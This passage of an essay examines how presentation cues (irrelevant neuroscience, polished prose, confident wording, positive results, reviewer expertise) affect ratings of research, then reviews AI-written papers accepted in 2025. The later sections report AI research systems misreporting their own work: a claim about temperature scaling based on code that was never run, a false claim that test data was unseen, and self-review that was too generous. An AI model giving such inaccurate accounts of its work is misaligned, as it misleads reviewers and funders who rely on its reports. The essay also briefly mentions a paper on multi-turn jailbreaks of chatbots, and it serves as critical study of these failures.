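If irrelevant neuroscience appeals to people because it describes the mind in terms of something more basic, then irrelevant chemistry should make a biological explanation more appealing. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this on 147 online workers and 112 undergraduates. The researchers ranked six sciences from social science down to physics and wrote explanations that mentioned either one science or that science and the one below it. For example, an explanation of why male lizards bob their heads at each other might end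 with a remark about testosterone. The versions differed in length by at most four words, and experts confirmed that the extra material explained nothing.

Explanations that mentioned a more basic science received an average rating of 1.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.04 for the others. The difference between good and bad explanations was more than five times as large. Within the individual sciences, the effect of mentioning a more basic science was clearly significant only for psychology and borderline for four others. In social science, adding psychology lowered the average rating from 1.13 to 0.90.

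Later attempts to reproduce this broader effect have failed. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications, records one failed attempt by a student project. That attempt is weak evidence, since it also found no statistically significant difference between good and bad explanations, which should have been easy to detect. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Lonergan and Nagel, 2025) provides stronger evidence from three preregistered online experiments, none of which reproduced the effect. In a conference poster on the work, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) reported that it made no difference whether the topic was politically controversial or whether the readers were liberal or conservative.

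The safest conclusion is that irrelevant neuroscience makes psychological explanations more appealing to non-experts, and that nobody has reliably shown the same effect for other pairs of sciences. Eriksson's finding about an equation also calls for caution, because the "hard science" sentences that were less effective than neuroscience came partly from mathematics.

### Brain images and charts

The evidence that pictures impress readers is weaker than the evidence for text. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel found that adding a picture of a brain scan to a news article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals" raised readers' agreement with it by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. The finding became popular, and other researchers often described it as stronger or broader than it was.

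Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the result but couldn't reproduce it reliably, so they ran ten replications with 1,971 people, using the original materials. They combined their data with McCabe and Castel's and estimated that the picture added 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Neither age nor education changed the result.

The article already discussed neuroscience, so a picture may have had little to add. But Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested explanations that were not originally about the brain, and adding a picture to the irrelevant sentence still raised ratings by only another 0.05 points. Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain scan means little to readers who can't interpret it. If so, pictures that help people understand a text might still affect how they judge it.

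In 2016 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that adding a simple bar chart to a description of a new drug made people more likely to believe in the drug, even though the chart only repeated a number from the text. They argued that charts persuade because people associate them with science. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried to replicate this in 2018 in four online experiments with 623 people in total. The chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. It did seem to help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only a little. Readers who understand the evidence better have good reason to change their ratings, so the effect of a useful chart isn't purely one of presentation.

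Both findings undermine the common assumption that scientific-looking pictures are especially persuasive. But they concern a single image beside a short text, so a paper full of professional figures might still influence a funder.

### Needlessly long words

Long words can make a writer less impressive to readers, contrary to what the guru effect might suggest. Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in 2006 by replacing words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms. Student readers were less willing to admit applicants whose essays had the longer words. In another experiment, he replaced long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and readers thought the simpler version's author was more intelligent.

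Processing fluency would predict these results. They don't rule out the guru effect, since an unknown applicant has little authority. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex abstracts did slightly better when no LLM had helped to write them. That seems to conflict with these results, but in real papers a complex abstract may describe more complex work, whereas Oppenheimer changed only the words.

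A longer synonym makes a familiar idea harder to read, but Eriksson's equation also seems to add a mathematical model. Readers who can't follow the equation can still assume that it contains extra work. The two cues may therefore affect ratings in opposite directions, even though both make the text harder to understand.

### Confident wording

Most studies of confidence concern advisers and witnesses, not researchers. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people forecasts by two imaginary financial advisers, one of whom gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to consider that adviser more knowledgeable.

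The advantage of sounding confident can disappear once people learn of a mistake. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors initially found a confident witness more credible than a less confident one. When both witnesses turned out to be wrong about a minor detail, the jurors put more trust in the one who had been unsure about that detail, taking the doubt as a sign of good judgment.

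Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in 2013 that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see how accurate they had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right, and people were less interested in paying to see their records. Outside readers of research may rarely see a comparable record. A funder who sees only a paper's stated conclusions, for example, is in much the same position as someone who has to pay for the adviser's record. If readers of research behave the same way as the people in the study, confident wording could both raise a paper's rating and make it less likely that anyone checks the work.

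### Which effects hold up?

Irrelevant neuroscience is the cue with the strongest evidence, but that evidence comes from experiments in which people rated explanations a few sentences long. Only Eriksson's experiment asked people with postgraduate degrees to rate research from its abstract, as a conference organiser might, and it is the one that nobody seems to have repeated.

| Cue | Effect on ratings by outside readers | Evidence |
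|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant neuroscience in a psychological explanation | Higher, by about 0.4 points out of 7 for bad explanations | Replicated many times, though the size varies with the material |
| Extra length | Higher | Several studies |
| Confident statements | Higher, at least until errors come to light | Several studies of advisers and witnesses, not of research papers |
| Needlessly long words | Lower | Several experiments by one researcher |
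| Irrelevant detail from a more basic science, outside psychology | Slightly higher in the original study | Three preregistered experiments found no general effect |
| Picture of a brain scan | Almost none | Ten replications, with a combined estimate close to zero |
| Simple chart | No reliable gain | Four replications failed to find the original effect |
| Meaningless equation | Higher, except among people with technical degrees | Tested once |

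## Does knowing the field protect a reviewer?

Some additions that impress outside readers don't impress people with more relevant training. Eriksson's meaningless equation didn't impress people with technical degrees, and the kind of irrelevant neuroscience that Weisberg and colleagues first tested didn't raise experts' ratings in a later experiment. Experts can dismiss an irrelevant equation because they know what it means. Knowing the field may help them less against smoother prose, because there is no irrelevant content to dismiss.

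### Edited and unedited papers

Feld, Lines and Ross (2024), in *Writing matters*, tested the effect of better prose on economists. They collected 30 papers from 22 doctoral students at New Zealand universities, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper. One improved the structure, for example by rearranging the introduction, and the other polished the sentences. The editors worked mainly on the title, abstract and introduction and were told not to change the content. The students then checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

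Thirty economists each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five in the edited one, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. The economists had received their doctorates 11 years earlier on average and refereed about six papers a year, and four were journal editors. They didn't know that some papers had been edited, and only six guessed afterwards that the study was about writing. The table gives the average effect of editing on their judgments, with confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

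| Economists' judgment | Effect of editing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | +0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 to 0.40 |
| Chance that they would accept it for a conference | +8.4 percentage points | 3 to 14 |
| Chance that they would reject it from a good journal without review | −5.1 percentage points | −12 to 2 |
| Chance that a good journal would publish it | +4.1 percentage points | 0 to 8 |
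| Quality of the writing | +0.20 standard deviations | −0.02 to 0.41 |

The conference result is the most secure. On average, economists put their chance of accepting an unedited paper at 59%, and editing raised it to about 67%. Editing raised overall quality by an estimated 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the true effect could be close to zero or about twice that. Editing seemed to help the worse-written half of the papers more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

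Feld and colleagues also asked 18 writing experts to judge ten papers each, again five original and five edited. The experts rated the writing of the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations higher. The economists' ratings of the writing rose by only a third of that, about as much as their ratings of the research. The economists may therefore have recognised only part of the improvement as better writing and credited some of it to the research.

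The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, although Feld and colleagues had asked for about eight. That much time is realistic for choosing conference papers or for a journal editor's first look, but a full review takes far longer. Careful reading might shrink the effect, since most of the edits were in the introduction, and a reviewer who works through the methods depends less on it. The economists also didn't necessarily specialize in the papers' topics. Feld and colleagues generally gave macroeconomics papers to macroeconomists and microeconomics papers to microeconomists, but both fields are very broad.

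Feld and colleagues argue that writing is an important part of a paper's quality because it makes ideas easier to understand, so they don't think reviewers should try to ignore it. A reader in a hurry may also judge the edited version more accurately if the original buried its main finding. On this view, the higher ratings are partly a correction, which mostly benefited students writing in a second language.

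But clear writing should expose a paper's weaknesses as well as its strengths. If editing only made the papers easier to judge, it should have raised the economists' ratings of good papers and lowered their ratings of bad ones, with no obvious reason for the average to rise. The average may have risen because readers assume the worst about a passage they can't follow, at least when they have no reason to trust the author. Testing this would require an independent measure of each paper's quality, such as a long review by specialists, and the experiment didn't include one.

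Two of the three researchers worked for the company that did the editing, but they registered their plan in advance and hid the editing from the economists, which limits how much their employment could have biased the results. Scott Armstrong found the opposite effect in a 1980 experiment. He altered the writing in the conclusions of four management papers, and academics rated the clearer versions lower, as the guru effect would predict. But he used only four papers and changed only one section of each.

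### Claimed results

A paper's claimed result is part of its substance, but it can act like a presentation cue if changing it affects reviewers' opinion of the parts that stay the same.

In 2010 Emerson, the orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold and colleagues published a test of this on reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. They invented a trial of whether patients given a dose of antibiotics before surgery need another 24 hours of them afterwards. One version of the manuscript reported that one treatment worked better, and the other reported no difference. The versions were otherwise identical, including the methods section and five deliberate errors. As Science News' *Journal bias* explains, Leopold's team chose a question whose answer was equally likely to affect patient care either way, so reviewers had little reason to find the positive version more useful. The reviewers knew that a test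 manuscript might arrive during the year, but not that this was it.

Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the identical methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Average number of planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |

All three differences were statistically significant across the two journals combined. At one journal, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At the second, the figures were 97% and 90%, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

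The error counts are probably the most worrying finding, because they suggest that the paper's result affected how hard reviewers looked as well as how generously they scored. These reviewers knew the field and had as much time as for any other review. They found more errors in the no-difference version, but still fewer than one in five on average.

Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment from around 1990 that varied only the language of a paper. Scandinavian reviewers overwhelmingly rated the paper as stronger when they read it in English than in their own language, and they more often missed its planted errors in the English version. They may have missed some of those errors simply because mistakes are harder to spot in a second language.

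### The penalty for finding nothing

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, ran a larger test with 480 researchers from leading economics departments. Each read four short descriptions of studies, and each description was randomly assigned to report either a sizeable effect or one close to zero. One of the studies tested whether $8,000 in aid helped low-income students complete a degree. The reported increase in completion was either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 in both versions, so the two estimates were equally precise.

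The economists thought the null versions were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.2). They also rated these versions 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality (0.25 to 0.50) and 0.33 lower in importance. Journal editors applied about the same penalty as doctoral students. So did specialists in econometrics, the branch of economics that develops statistical methods, who should be the least likely to mistake a null result for a poor measurement.

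Penalizing a null result could be reasonable if readers had good grounds to expect an effect, because the result might then be a sign that something had gone wrong. Such a penalty should shrink when experts predict a null result. Chopra and colleagues told some respondents what other experts had predicted, and found that the penalty did not shrink when those experts had predicted a null result.

In a second experiment, 95 doctoral students and early-career researchers rated null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant results with the same standard errors. Chopra and colleagues suspect that researchers use statistical significance as a shortcut when they judge precision. Some respondents may instead have compared the standard error with the size of the effect, which would make their answers less mistaken than they appear.

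Only 3.4% of the researchers invited to the main experiment completed it, and they read summaries, not papers. The evidence from real submissions is less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* compared submitted medical manuscripts and found that those with positive results had 1.30 times the odds of publication, after adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality. The 95% confidence interval, 0.87 to 1.96, is consistent with no effect or a large one. Real submissions are also hard to interpret because researchers may submit only their best null studies, whereas an experiment can vary only the result.

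### Reviewers close to the topic

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) measured how the distance between experts' own work and the proposals they judged affected their scores. They recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers at a US medical school that was awarding grants for research on hormone-related disease. Some had published on the disease, and others had no connection to it. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.

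A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to every proposal, and Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own publications. The less the keywords overlapped, the higher the evaluator tended to score the proposal. The most distant evaluators gave scores 0.86 points higher than the closest (standard error 0.33), after adjusting for differences between proposals and for how generous each evaluator was in general. The relationship was linear, with no sudden change at the edge of the field.

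The outsiders gave higher scores than the experts, but their scores were no more scattered. A funder can recruit more reviewers to average out their random errors, but that won't remove a leniency they all share.

Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more about a proposal, and that most of the extra things are flaws. A proposal's merits are easy to see, while problems with its feasibility or methods may be visible only to someone who has done similar work. This seems plausible, especially since applicants advertise the merits themselves. But the researchers reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not record which flaws each evaluator saw. They also didn't vary how the proposals were written, so the experiment can't show how much of the outsiders' leniency came from accepting the applicants' account of their work.

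A lower score is not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows the true quality of the 150 proposals. Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, and how close their own work was to the topic made no detectable difference to that tendency. Every evaluator was a leading medical researcher, so the gap between a specialist and, say, a manager with no medical training could be larger or take a different form.

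Later evidence from ordinary grant reviews is consistent with the main result. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. The reviewers knew the applicants' names, and those who rated their own expertise more highly tended to give harsher scores. Nearly all the reviewers considered themselves fairly expert, so this difference appeared even within a narrow range of self-rated expertise. Reviewing experience may also matter. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who rated many applications were stricter and more reliable than those who rated few.

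### Knowledge and favour

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were both better informed about projects in their own area and more biased in favour of them.

An earlier version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains how to distinguish reviewers' knowledge of an area from bias towards it. If reviewers know more about an area, its strong applications should do better and its weak ones worse. If they favour the area, all its applications should do better. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the panels that judged them and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

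Li compared applicants at the same NIH panel meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Keeping the total equal was important because better scientists get more citations, so applicants with close reviewers may also be better scientists. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation.

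The panels were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when a permanent member was close to the applicant. Li measured an application's quality by the publications and citations from the proposed work, including work that the NIH had declined to fund. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. This net loss is small, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they partly reflect a topic's popularity.

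Li measured whether reviewers had cited the applicant, while Boudreau and colleagues hid applicants' names and measured only overlap in topic. A reviewer who cites an applicant has a connection to that person's work and may want it to succeed. The NIH panels Li studied also discuss applications before voting, so a well-informed member can argue for one. Seeing the applicant's name can't be the whole explanation, because Gallo and colleagues found that reviewers closer to the topic were harsher even when they knew the name. Names also matter in other ways, such as through an author's fame, which The Scientist's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* discusses, but fame isn't a matter of presentation.

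The two studies suggest different problems with relying on outsiders. If a funder supports every proposal above a fixed score, lenient outsiders will let more weak ones through. The NIH mostly avoids this by ranking applications against others from the same panel, so a panel that is equally generous to everyone doesn't fund more applications, though it can still fund the wrong ones. Li's results imply that when reviewers close to the work leave the panel, a weak application loses sympathetic reviewers who are also the most likely to notice that it is weak.

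### The materials-laboratory paper

The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor faced a similar problem in late 2024 with the preprint on AI in a materials laboratory that MIT disowned in May 2025. The student who wrote it reported that AI-assisted teams at a US company with over 1,000 researchers discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Autor said "I was floored" in a newspaper report quoted in Sandwichman's *Artificial intelligence creates more academic dishonesty than it detects!* (2025).

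Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the student was still taking core classes. The paper nevertheless spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service referred to it, and the student had submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal.

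The doubts came from outside economics and formal peer review. Ha (2025), in *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*, reports that a computer scientist raised them directly with Acemoglu and Autor.

*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), a blog post published on the day of MIT's announcement, describes what looked wrong to someone who knew the industry. Its author considered whether the company in the paper could be 3M, DuPont, Dow or Corning. None fitted well, particularly because about a third of the laboratory's work supposedly involved metals and alloys. The author also asked why a large company would run a careful randomised trial on its own staff and then give the data to a first-year doctoral student instead of publishing the findings itself.

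Only the doubt about metals requires knowledge of the materials industry. Economists are well equipped to ask about the company's motives, so their unfamiliarity with laboratories is probably not the full explanation. An exciting result may have made them less inclined to question where the data came from, as it apparently did with Leopold's reviewers. They may also have trusted a student in their own department. A single case isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

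Later reporting suggests that the data had no genuine source. According to Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, which reproduces parts of the newspaper investigation, 3M and Corning both said they had not run the experiment or shared data with the student. The student had told classmates in a group chat that the agreement to use the data was fake. Even an expert economist could not have established this from the text, but someone who asked to speak to the company might have.

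The economists' approval probably also influenced people who knew less than they did. In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, the writer admits to having read the paper and taken its findings at face value. Outside readers who saw two eminent economists praise the paper had little reason to suspect that the praise covered only the economics. Slashdot quotes MIT as saying that it went public because the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI in science even though no journal had published it.

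### Where expertise helps

Expertise seems to help reviewers most when they can recognise a cue as irrelevant. Neuroscience experts even rated good explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. Reviewers also score proposals less leniently the closer their own work is to the topic, at least when they score individually.

Better prose still raises experts' ratings when they read quickly. The model with two readers predicts a larger effect on outsiders, but nobody seems to have given the same edited and unedited papers to both groups. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the editing affected economists' ratings less than it would have affected, for example, a civil servant's.

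Professional experience most clearly fails to protect reviewers from a preference for positive results. Editors penalised null results about as much as doctoral students did, and orthopaedic reviewers penalised them without a tight time limit. Experience may even teach the preference, since researchers learn from their own rejections which results journals tend to accept. But Chopra and colleagues compared junior economists with senior ones, all trained in the field. People from outside economics might care less about statistical significance or be even more impressed by a large effect.

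## What did the AI-written papers accepted in 2025 show?

In early 2025, three companies submitted papers written by AI research systems to human reviewers, and each soon reported a success. The best-documented case is The AI Scientist-v2, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academics in Canada and Britain. Its makers published most of the reviews and their own check of the code, so readers can compare the problems reviewers raised with the problems the papers had.

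### How people chose the papers

Given a broad topic, The AI Scientist-v2 proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and drafts a paper. A model that can read images checks the figures for faults such as unclear labels and missing legends.

The makers agreed with the organisers of an ICLR 2025 workshop to submit three papers. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", encourages negative results and received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. The makers and organisers agreed in advance to withdraw any AI-written paper that was accepted, because researchers had not yet decided whether such papers belong in the same venues as human work.

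Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) described the human role as supplying the topic and picking three papers. Nobody edited the text, but the team was highly selective. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the team chose two ideas from a pool of 25 and a third from a pool of 136. The system attempted each idea several times and produced 37 write-ups, of which the team discarded 34.

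The team first checked that an idea suited the workshop, and then that the code ran and matched the idea. In the last stage, "Paper Polish", they looked for missing citations, broken or duplicated figures, unclear legends and papers of the wrong length. As the team points out, the three papers would have existed without any screening, among many worse ones. The workshop's scores therefore describe the best of the system's output, not a typical paper.

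| Paper's subject | Write-ups to choose from | Reviewers' published scores (out of 10) | Makers' own score for a workshop (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty meant to help networks generalise | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 5 |
| Wrongly labelled training data | 7 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Recognising crop pests | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 3 |

The first paper's average score of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the workshop's usual threshold. The organisers made no final decision because they knew the makers would withdraw it, but later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

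### What the successful paper claimed

The paper is about *compositional generalisation*, a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist-v2 trained a small network to do arithmetic and added a penalty for large changes in its internal state from one symbol to the next. The paper defines the penalty as

*L* = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ ‖*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*ₜ‖²

where *T* is the number of symbols in the expression and *h*ₜ is the network's hidden state, its running memory, after symbol *t*. Training then minimises the error in the answers plus this penalty multiplied by a chosen weight.

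The network was an LSTM, a long-established design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The system trained it on 1,000 expressions such as 3+4 and tested it on another 200. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. A heavier penalty made the measured changes smaller, but accuracy didn't improve and sometimes fell. The paper concluded that the penalty might interfere with learning the task.

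### What the reviewers missed

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) prints two of the three reviews and summarises all three. The reviewers liked the clear account of a failed idea, but wanted a better reason for expecting the penalty to help, and tests on other tasks and other kinds of network. The system's makers agreed with much of this and also found several errors that neither the printed reviews nor the summary mentions.

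Some mistakes were visible in the paper. It credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook rather than to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. According to an appendix, adding attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, made little difference to accuracy, but the figure beside that claim showed the version with attention reaching 100%. One reviewer wrote that the paper had tested only an LSTM and wondered whether attention would help. The appendix covered both attention and a simpler kind of network, so this reviewer probably hadn't read it closely.

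Other errors were apparent only from the code. The system had applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input symbol, instead of to the hidden state. That would push the representations of different symbols closer together and make a 3 harder to tell from a 7, which might be enough to explain why accuracy sometimes fell. The reviewer who gave the paper a score of 7 praised the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations", which the system had described but not used.

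The most serious error was that the test set overlapped with the training set. The code drew both at random from the same small pool and didn't remove duplicates. The makers generated the data ten times and found that, on average, about 57% of the test set was also in the training set. According to the paper, however, the network had not seen any of the 200 test expressions during training, which is essential if the test is to measure generalisation.

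The true overlap was probably much greater. The function that the makers print joins two digits from 1 to 9 with one operator, so addition and multiplication allow only 2 × 81 = 162 different expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training expressions all miss any given expression is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test expression should have appeared in training (about 95% with all four operators). Counting each shared expression once gives about 115, and dividing that by the 200 test items, many of which are repeats, gives the reported 57%. If this is right, the experiment mostly measured how well the network remembered sums it had already seen, and its negative result is almost no evidence about generalisation.

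| Problem | Where it could be found | Did the reviewers raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reason for expecting the penalty to work | Main text | Yes |
| Only artificial arithmetic tasks | Main text | Yes |
| LSTM credited to the wrong authors | Main text | No |
| Claim about attention contradicted by the figure | Appendix | No |
| Penalty applied to a different part of the network | Code | No |
| Test expressions repeated from training | Code | No |

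A careful reader might have suspected the last problem by counting the possible short sums. But the paper also mentions expressions with more operators, which would make the pool much larger, so a reader couldn't confirm or rule out the problem from the text alone.

The second printed review gave the paper a 6 with a confidence rating of 2, which on the workshop's form meant the reviewer quite likely hadn't understood central parts of it. The reviewer who gave it a 7 was fairly confident. The makers, who had seen the code, gave the paper only a 5, a borderline acceptance for a workshop. They concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference.

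### The two rejected papers

The paper on wrongly labelled data examined how such errors affect a model's confidence in its answers. It claimed that temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfidence, helped only slightly. The system had written code for temperature scaling but never ran it, so the claim had no basis. One reviewer couldn't see how the abstract's main claim followed from the rest of the paper. The other called the paper unfinished, pointing to unreadable figures and question marks in place of citations, and said the effect of temperature scaling was unclear.

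The pest paper described "multi-dataset training", but the system had trained a separate model on each dataset. One dataset consisted of medical images, which have no obvious connection to crops. The paper also listed the pest dataset at 25,126 images, but the makers had downloaded it for the system and cut it to about a tenth of that size. The reviewer who scored the paper 3 thought the background and motivation were well written but the experiments were unclear, and objected that a paper about real-world farming contained no real-world test. Another reviewer gave it a 7, called it generally well structured, and asked mainly for more references.

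These reviews are some evidence that looking scientific isn't enough for a paper to convince reviewers. Most of the reviewers saw that the two papers' evidence didn't support their conclusions. But these papers also looked worse. Both still had question marks in place of citations, and the one on labels repeated several figures, even though the makers had screened for these faults. It is hard to know whether the reviewers would have been as suspicious of the same experiments in a tidier manuscript.

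### Zochi, Carl and Agents4Science

The other two companies gave their systems more help. Autoscience submitted papers by its system, Carl, to an ICLR 2025 track for very short papers. People wrote the related-work section, polished the language and corrected the citations and formatting. Reviewers recommended rejection on average, according to Sakana AI, but the track is meant to be inclusive and accepted the work.

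Intology described its system, Zochi, as working with people. Yamada and colleagues report that people steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures by hand. Sakana AI competes with both companies and has an interest in presenting its own system as the most autonomous. Still, if these accounts are right, people did some of the work that most affects how a paper looks, so the acceptances can't show how well the systems' papers would have fared if the systems had presented them unaided.

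Zochi's record is in one way the strongest of the three. After ICLR workshops accepted its papers, the far more selective main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted an extended version of one of them, which is better evidence of quality. The paper describes a method for getting past chatbots' safeguards over several turns of conversation, and reports success rates of 100% against GPT-3.5 and 97% against GPT-4. But unlike the Sakana AI paper, it reported a striking result, which can make reviewers less critical of the methods, as it did in Leopold's experiment with orthopaedic reviewers.

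An ICLR spokesperson told TechCrunch in March 2025 that Intology and Autoscience, unlike Sakana AI, had not informed the conference's leaders before submitting. Some academics complained that the companies were using volunteers' work without consent to test and publicise their products. Sakana AI's approach was fairer to reviewers but made the test less natural. Reviewers who expect AI-written papers may look harder for mistakes, which would make the errors that Sakana AI's reviewers missed more notable.

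In October 2025 the online conference Agents4Science invited papers whose lead authors were AI systems. AI systems also reviewed the papers first, and human experts then assessed the most promising ones. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of them, found them technically correct but neither interesting nor important, and worried that technical skill could mask poor scientific judgment. This is one expert's opinion, but checking the code wouldn't reveal the problem she describes.

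### How much did presentation matter?

Nobody gave reviewers a plainly written version of the Sakana AI paper, so its scores can't show how much presentation raised them.

The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted about 97% of the time, so getting one paper through is not much of an achievement. No more than one would be accepted about a fifth of the time, so the AI-written papers did somewhat worse than expected for three typical submissions, though with so few papers this could easily be chance.

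The paper reported a failure, so it probably didn't impress reviewers with an exciting result. A failure would have been a disadvantage at most venues, but it matched this workshop's theme, and the reviewer with low confidence gave that as a main reason for accepting the paper. Sakana AI anticipated criticism of its choice of workshop and replied that science needs places to publish negative results. That is a good argument for having such workshops, but accepting a negative result unchecked is risky because a badly built experiment often finds nothing even when there is an effect.

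Presentation may have helped in a more limited way, by not giving reviewers a reason for suspicion. The successful paper was chosen from the largest set of write-ups, and reviewers didn't complain about its formatting, as they did with the other two. It also had the most coherent research of the three, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its presentation from that of its research.

The case shows that a paper with a passable idea that looks finished can meet a low standard for acceptance while reviewers overlook errors that undermine its main finding. Human authors benefit from this too, as Leopold's experiment with planted errors showed. Machine authorship also doesn't mean that a paper lacks substance, because AI has since produced major proved results in mathematics.

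### The *Nature* paper and its reception

In March 2026 *Nature* published the makers' full account of the project. Sakana AI announced that the workshop paper had outscored 55% of human-written papers and called the submission a "Turing Test" of science, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. The journal was less impressed by the research. An editorial in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026) described the workshop paper's finding as unusually underwhelming and said the editors were interested in how the system had done the work.

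In places, the makers also advise against taking the system's papers at face value, and suggest treating them as hints of ideas that might be worth following up. One of their examples, from an earlier version of the system, shows why this can be difficult for an outside reader. The system had designed an image-generating model with two branches, one meant to capture broad structure and the other fine detail, and tested it on simple two-dimensional shapes. The paper described the method in precise mathematics and included new kinds of plots. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs, and the new design did produce better samples.

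However, the makers doubted the paper's explanation of why. They saw nothing in the design that would make one branch specialise in broad structure and the other in detail, and because of a coding error, the layer meant to enlarge the second branch's input had almost no effect. They remark that finding the paper's true shortcomings takes some knowledge of the field. But even a reader without that knowledge could see that the paper was wrong to report a "3.3% improvement" on one dataset, where the score had risen from 0.090 to 0.093 and lower scores are better.

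The *Nature* paper also presents evidence that newer language models produce better papers. An automated reviewer scored the papers, and its makers found that it agrees with human conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. But it reads only the finished manuscript, not the code or logs, so a funder who relied on its scores couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better research and how much from better write-ups. The automated reviewer might also miss the kinds of error that the workshop's reviewers missed.

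Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, considers peer review an unreliable measure of a paper's quality, especially in AI research, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article on automated research. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, Kapoor and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing credit to work on each. The original authors then graded the results, since they know the question better than almost any reviewer and have more reason to read closely.

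The AI-written papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The system handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and catching its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't reconsider when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too generously. Its conclusions kept narrowing until they meant little.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Some experts thought a system with tighter controls would avoid some of the problems. The scores also don't separate substance from presentation, because the papers' writing and formatting fell below standard too.

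## How do ratings change once the work is carried out or audited?

Reviewers scored the Sakana AI papers from the manuscripts, and the makers found the worst errors only when they checked the code. Other teams have studied how much judgments based on a written text change once people know more. Some had researchers carry out proposed ideas and compared the ratings before and after. Others asked experts to search for an idea's unacknowledged sources, or gave reviewers a paper's code and data.

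### Ideas in a single style

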